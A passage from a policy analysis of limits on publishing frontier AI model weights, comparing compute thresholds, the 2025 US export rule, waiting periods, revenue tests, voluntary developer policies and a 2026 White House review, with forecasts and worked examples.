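| 2-fold | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4-fold | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 13 months | 11 months | 6 months |

Controls would have to raise costs about threefold if a is 6, or nearly fourfold if a is 10, to lengthen a six-month lag to a year. The follower could cancel the effect by spending more, and a developer that distils American models needs less computation. But a chip shortage also leaves fewer chips for experiments, so Chinese developers might discover better methods more slowly, an effect the formula doesn't include.

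People disagree about whether chip controls have worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls may even have helped Chinese companies by forcing them to become more efficient.

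This doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Usage also depends on price as much as on ability. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes the more moderate view that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. A delay might be enough for a release limit, since the limit's purpose is to gain time.

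If Moonshot did use banned chips for K3, companies can evade the controls, but a leading Chinese developer also thought the chips were worth breaking the rules for, so better enforcement might widen the gap. However, after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials tried to create demand for domestic chips by discouraging companies from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese alternatives. China seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for independence later, which would make the controls less useful over time.

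Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that cutting foreigners off drives them to Chinese models. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive and advertised it as free of such restrictions. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the directive affected its marketing more than the supply of models. But a foreign company that lost access to Fable for 18 days had a good reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve.

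An agreement between the United States and China would deal with foreign releases directly. It would be much easier to verify than MIRI's proposed limit on training, because each government could see whether the other's companies had posted a forbidden model. It would be harder to tell an accidental leak from a deliberate one, or to establish how much compute had been used to train a published model.

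A joint limit would be hard to agree on because China would give up more than the United States. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, while openness is central to how Chinese companies compete. The United States might have to offer something in return. Chinese developers most lack advanced chips, but supplying them would weaken the export controls meant to widen the gap. Other countries could also publish models, but several of theirs, including ones from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, build on Alibaba's Qwen and would fall behind if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work.

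### Telling which case holds

Governments can measure f while a dangerous ability is still rare. Each time a closed American model reaches a new level in hacking or biology, testers could record the date and then run the same private tests on every major foreign open model until one reaches that level. They should do the same for American open models to estimate d. General benchmarks aren't enough, as K3's weakness in hacking showed.

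The lag's response to policy changes would be more informative than the averages. If the lag grew after a crackdown on chip smuggling or distillation, and grew most for the developers who had relied on them, an American limit backed by such a crackdown could gain useful time. If the lag stayed at a few months, or Chinese developers began to lead, a limit would gain almost nothing unless China also restricted publication. The clearest sign of such a restriction would be a Chinese company keeping its best model's weights private after a government review while still publishing weaker ones.

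## Ways to set and update a limit

Ball warned that a fixed threshold covers more developers as computation gets cheaper, while better training methods let increasingly capable models stay below it. A government can keep a release limit fixed, change it on a schedule, tie it to the best public model, or replace it with a waiting period.

### How many models a fixed number will cover

A fixed limit is the easiest to obey, because a developer planning a training run knows what the limit will be when the run ends. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models, open and closed, will exceed several fixed thresholds. They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that the share used for training is divided among large and small runs as it was from 2017 to 2023. The table shows their median totals at the end of each year.

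| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |

The early count was close to the forecast. There were 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that rate, there would be about 45 by the end of 2025. Two models had passed 10^26 by April, a rate of about seven a year. Counts this small are weak evidence about 2028. The totals may also be too low, because Kumar and Manning used a database that lists only notable models.

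A publication limit would affect far fewer developers, because companies keep most of their largest models closed. Even Kimi K3 probably took less than half of 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Raising the number and lowering it

To keep the number of covered models from growing, a regulator could cover only those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which an agency with a fixed staff could manage. But the threshold would rise whenever somebody trained a bigger model. A company could then publish weights that had been too dangerous to publish a month earlier, just because another company had finished a larger private run. The regulator would also have to know how much compute that run took, which developers often keep secret.

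Keeping the same abilities under control requires lowering the number. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of a each year, a limit that starts at L₀ should be

L₀ / a^t

after t years. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the limit after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 if a is 3 and 10^24 if a is 10. Since published estimates of a run from about 3 to 60, officials could easily lower the limit much too fast or too slowly.

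The two aims soon require very different limits. Suppose a government sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, when the forecast puts 24 models above it. If the limit stays the same, 81 models will be above it two years later. If it falls threefold a year, nearly 165 will be. If it rises fivefold a year, matching the growth of the largest runs, it will reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, with between 3 and 27 models above it. The rising limit would by then be 225 times the falling one.

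This conflict is worse for a testing rule than for a ban, because testers have to spend time on every extra model, while a government enforcing a ban mainly has to notice when someone posts forbidden weights. Each extra model a ban covers hurts the developers who can't publish it and the people who would have used it. That harm is hardest to justify once an equally capable model is public, and one American rule took this into account.

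### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. The rule put these weights in a new category, 4E091, which covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

The bureau chose that number partly because controlling weaker models would achieve little, since companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers offered their own. It also cited agreement among government experts that the next generation, at 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. Officials would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 allied countries and territories. Companies based in those places could also keep the weights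 in most other countries if they met security standards. The rule placed no new restriction on selling access to a model over the internet.

The US AI Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the conditions for approved foreign data centres were also not to prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

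The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that anyone with bad intentions could download the open-weight model, and so would have "no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one.

Under this exemption, the limit on a model lasts until somebody has matched it and published the result, whether that takes six months or five years. Most other limits depend on a guess about how long matching a model will take. With the exemption, officials only have to compare two existing models. They don't have to estimate algorithmic progress or decide whether the later developer distilled the original model.

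The binding text turned this comparison into a count of operations. It exempted a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best public one. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 and is almost certainly weaker than Kimi K3, which took much less compute to train. The reasoning in the rule's introduction would therefore exempt Grok 3's weights, but the binding text would still require a licence for them, because xAI used more operations than a K3-level model now requires.

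The compute limit could also err in the other direction. The bureau noted that closed developers had secret methods that got more capability from the same amount of compute. A company using them could stay below the limit and still have a model stronger than any public one.

To give exporters certainty, the bureau added that the count "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose matching the best public model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, so a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is exempt. If new methods cut the requirement to 10^26, the closed model stays exempt, which is sensible because a public model is still at least as good. But a developer could now use the new methods and 2.9 × 10^26 operations to train a far stronger model, and that would be exempt too. Comparing the models' abilities instead would exempt the older closed model but not the stronger one, though it would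 take more work.

The rule treated distillation more strictly than the European Commission does. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher. The student model that totalled 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP under the European count would total about 5.1 × 10^26 under the American rule, because the total would include the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train its teacher.

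Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the department began to rescind the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. At the same time, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that this announcement was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury inferred in May 2026 that the original rule was still legally in effect, although the government has abandoned it in practice.

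### Tying publication to the best public model

A publication limit could use the same comparison and let developers publish the weights of any model no more capable than the best existing open-weight model. This would allow harmless late releases, such as a new model equal to Llama 3.1 405B, while holding back models with new abilities. The limit would currently hold back a fairly narrow range of models. In the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models averaged 8 points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

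However, developers bound by the limit could never raise it. If the United States adopted it alone, American companies could match the best Chinese open-weight model but not overtake it, and the limit would rise only when a Chinese company published something better. If every country adopted it, open models would stop improving.

A margin would solve this. For example, the law could let developers publish models trained with similar methods and up to twice the compute of the best public model. If that model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one developer could publish a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and another could then publish one trained with 2 × 10^26. The law would also need a minimum interval between steps, perhaps six months. Otherwise a company could take both steps in a week, before anyone learned anything from the first.

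Officials should also compare dangerous abilities directly. The export rule relied on a combination of widely used benchmarks. A new model that matched K3 on those benchmarks but was much better at hacking would pass the comparison and still add a serious risk.

### Waiting periods

A government could instead make developers wait a set time before publishing a model above the threshold. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily when it took nine months to release the full GPT-2. With a waiting period, developers know when they can publish, researchers eventually get access to the weights, and officials don't need to estimate how fast methods improve.

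It works only as long as nobody else publishes an equal model. Let T be the waiting period and f the time until a developer outside the law publishes a match. If the company would otherwise have published at once, the public gets the ability later by

min(T, f),

the smaller of the two. If f is six months, a two-year wait delays public access no longer than a six-month one, but it keeps the company's own weights from researchers for another eighteen months.

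If the waiting period starts when training ends, a developer can use up most of it before anyone outside knows what the model can do. Starting it when the developer gives the model to government testers, or first sells access to the model, would give defenders the whole period to prepare. Even then, a fixed wait will be too short for some dangers, such as those that call for a new vaccine, so officials would need a way to extend it.

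The 2025 export rule contained a delay of this kind for chips. It let each approved foreign operator install computing power equal to about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, with the limit rising in published steps to about 320,000 by 2027. The bureau chose these amounts to keep such clusters about 12 months behind the ones needed for the most advanced models. A release limit could also rise on a timetable meant to keep it a year behind the largest training runs. If those runs keep growing fivefold a year, the limit would be about a fifth of their compute. Companies could plan around the timetable, but the limit would be too high or too low if the growth forecast was wrong. The bureau set its amounts only through 2027 and left later ones to an annual review.

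### Adding a revenue or spending test

Several laws and proposals, including Anthropic's framework, combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue or spending. As a limit on weights, this combination becomes less effective over time. At $2.95 per chip-hour, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $410 million today, and few companies without large revenues or rich investors can pay for it. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, training a model of the same ability will cost about $27 million in two years. Many companies with little revenue could afford that, and the test would exempt them all.

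The effect also depends on whether the rule requires crossing both thresholds or just one. If both are required, a developer can avoid the rule by staying under either. If one is enough, the rule would cover everything a very large company publishes, including efficient models such as GPT-5 that might fall below 10^26 FLOP. That is reasonable for deciding whose models to test, but far too broad for a ban, because Google couldn't publish even a model small enough to run on a phone.

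### One model under each design

Suppose a company has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The best public model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP with similar methods, and the largest run anywhere took 10^27. Over the next two years, training methods become three times as efficient each year, and the largest runs grow fivefold each year. By then, the best public model has taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the new methods, which is equivalent to 1.35 × 10^27 with today's. It is therefore clearly better than the company's model, which anyone could now match by training a new model with only 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what the company may publish.

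| Rule | The model now | The same model in two years | A new, equally capable model in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed limit of 10^26 | no | no | yes |
| 10^26, falling threefold a year | no | no | no |
| a tenth of the largest run | no | yes | yes |
| no more compute than the best public model | no | no | yes |
| no more capable than the best public model | no | yes | yes |
| one-year wait above 10^26 | no | yes | yes |
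| 10^26, only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | only if the developer is small | only if the developer is small | yes |

The fixed limit gives the oddest result, because in two years it forbids releasing the old weights but allows releasing new ones with the same capabilities. The falling limit treats the two models alike, but it forbids releasing either, even though anyone can by then download a better one. Comparing compute with the best public model fails for the same reason as the export rule's count, since the old model used more compute than that model but is less capable.

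Three of the rules would allow the old model's release within two years, but only the one that compares abilities would do so because a better model is public. If open models had stopped improving in the meantime, that rule would still block the release, while the one-year wait would allow it. The limit set at a tenth of the largest run is the most dangerous of the three. After two years it would be 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a company could publish a model trained with nearly seventeen times the compute of the best public one.

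A legislature could both lower the compute threshold as methods improve, so that new models with dangerous abilities don't fall below it, and exempt any model whose dangerous abilities are no greater than those of models already public. The threshold would then determine only which models officials have to compare with public ones.

### Voluntary release policies

Developers can also set their own limits. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 committed the company not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out certain catastrophic attacks, unless it could first reduce the risk, but set no limit on compute or cost. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did use compute, but to decide when to test models. One trigger for new tests was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computation.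 This measure adjusts automatically for algorithmic progress, as a falling limit tries to do, but only the developer has the information to calculate it.

A policy based on a model's abilities avoids most of the problems of a compute threshold. But the company developing the model writes the policy, runs the tests and can revise both, and it faces the most pressure to revise them when a competitor has just published something impressive.

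### The White House review

The American government's voluntary programme doesn't use compute either. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On 4 August the White House described the resulting framework to the main AI companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, the framework covers closed American models whose benchmark results show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability.

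American open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua adds that the government might later review exempt models that made a breakthrough in capability. The details are hard to check because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

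A "state-of-the-art" threshold rises as models improve, much as a limit tied to the largest training run rises as runs grow. A model that qualifies for review today may not qualify in a year, although it can do the same damage. Companies and officials may also disagree about what the phrase means, as the Wall Street Journal pointed out in a report that Xinhua cites.

The exemption has probably made little difference so far, because open models still trail closed ones at hacking, as AISI found, and few would count as state-of-the-art. It would matter if an American company published the weights of a frontier model. The company could avoid the review that way, even though releasing the weights is riskier than selling access.

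### When a rival publishes

A developer that adopts a voluntary limit loses customers, recruits and goodwill for as long as the limit lasts. Once a rival publishes an equally capable model, the developer has little reason to keep the limit, so the least cautious developer able to build such a model decides when the limit ends for everyone.

The number of developers matters a great deal. If each of n developers independently has a chance q of publishing within a year, the chance that none of them does is

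(1 − q)^n.

With q at 10%, that is 59% for five developers and 35% for ten. As training gets cheaper, n grows, so a promise that three companies could keep may fail when twenty can build the same model.

Because everyone can see a breach, the others can punish the offender, for example by refusing to share security research with it. A promise to withhold a model until an equal one is public is also easier to keep than an unconditional promise, because it ends when it stops being useful.

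Commercial interest is a stronger support, because Anthropic sells access to its models and so loses little by keeping the weights private. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a commentary on the informal restrictions around Anthropic's Mythos, argues that they will hold only while Mythos keeps a meaningful lead over the best open-weight model and the White House keeps applying pressure. It contrasts them with nuclear controls, which have 70 years of law behind them. Judging by the measured lag of open-weight models in hacking, any one model might keep such a lead for about half a year.

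A promise among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so it couldn't delay public access to a new ability any longer than an American law would.
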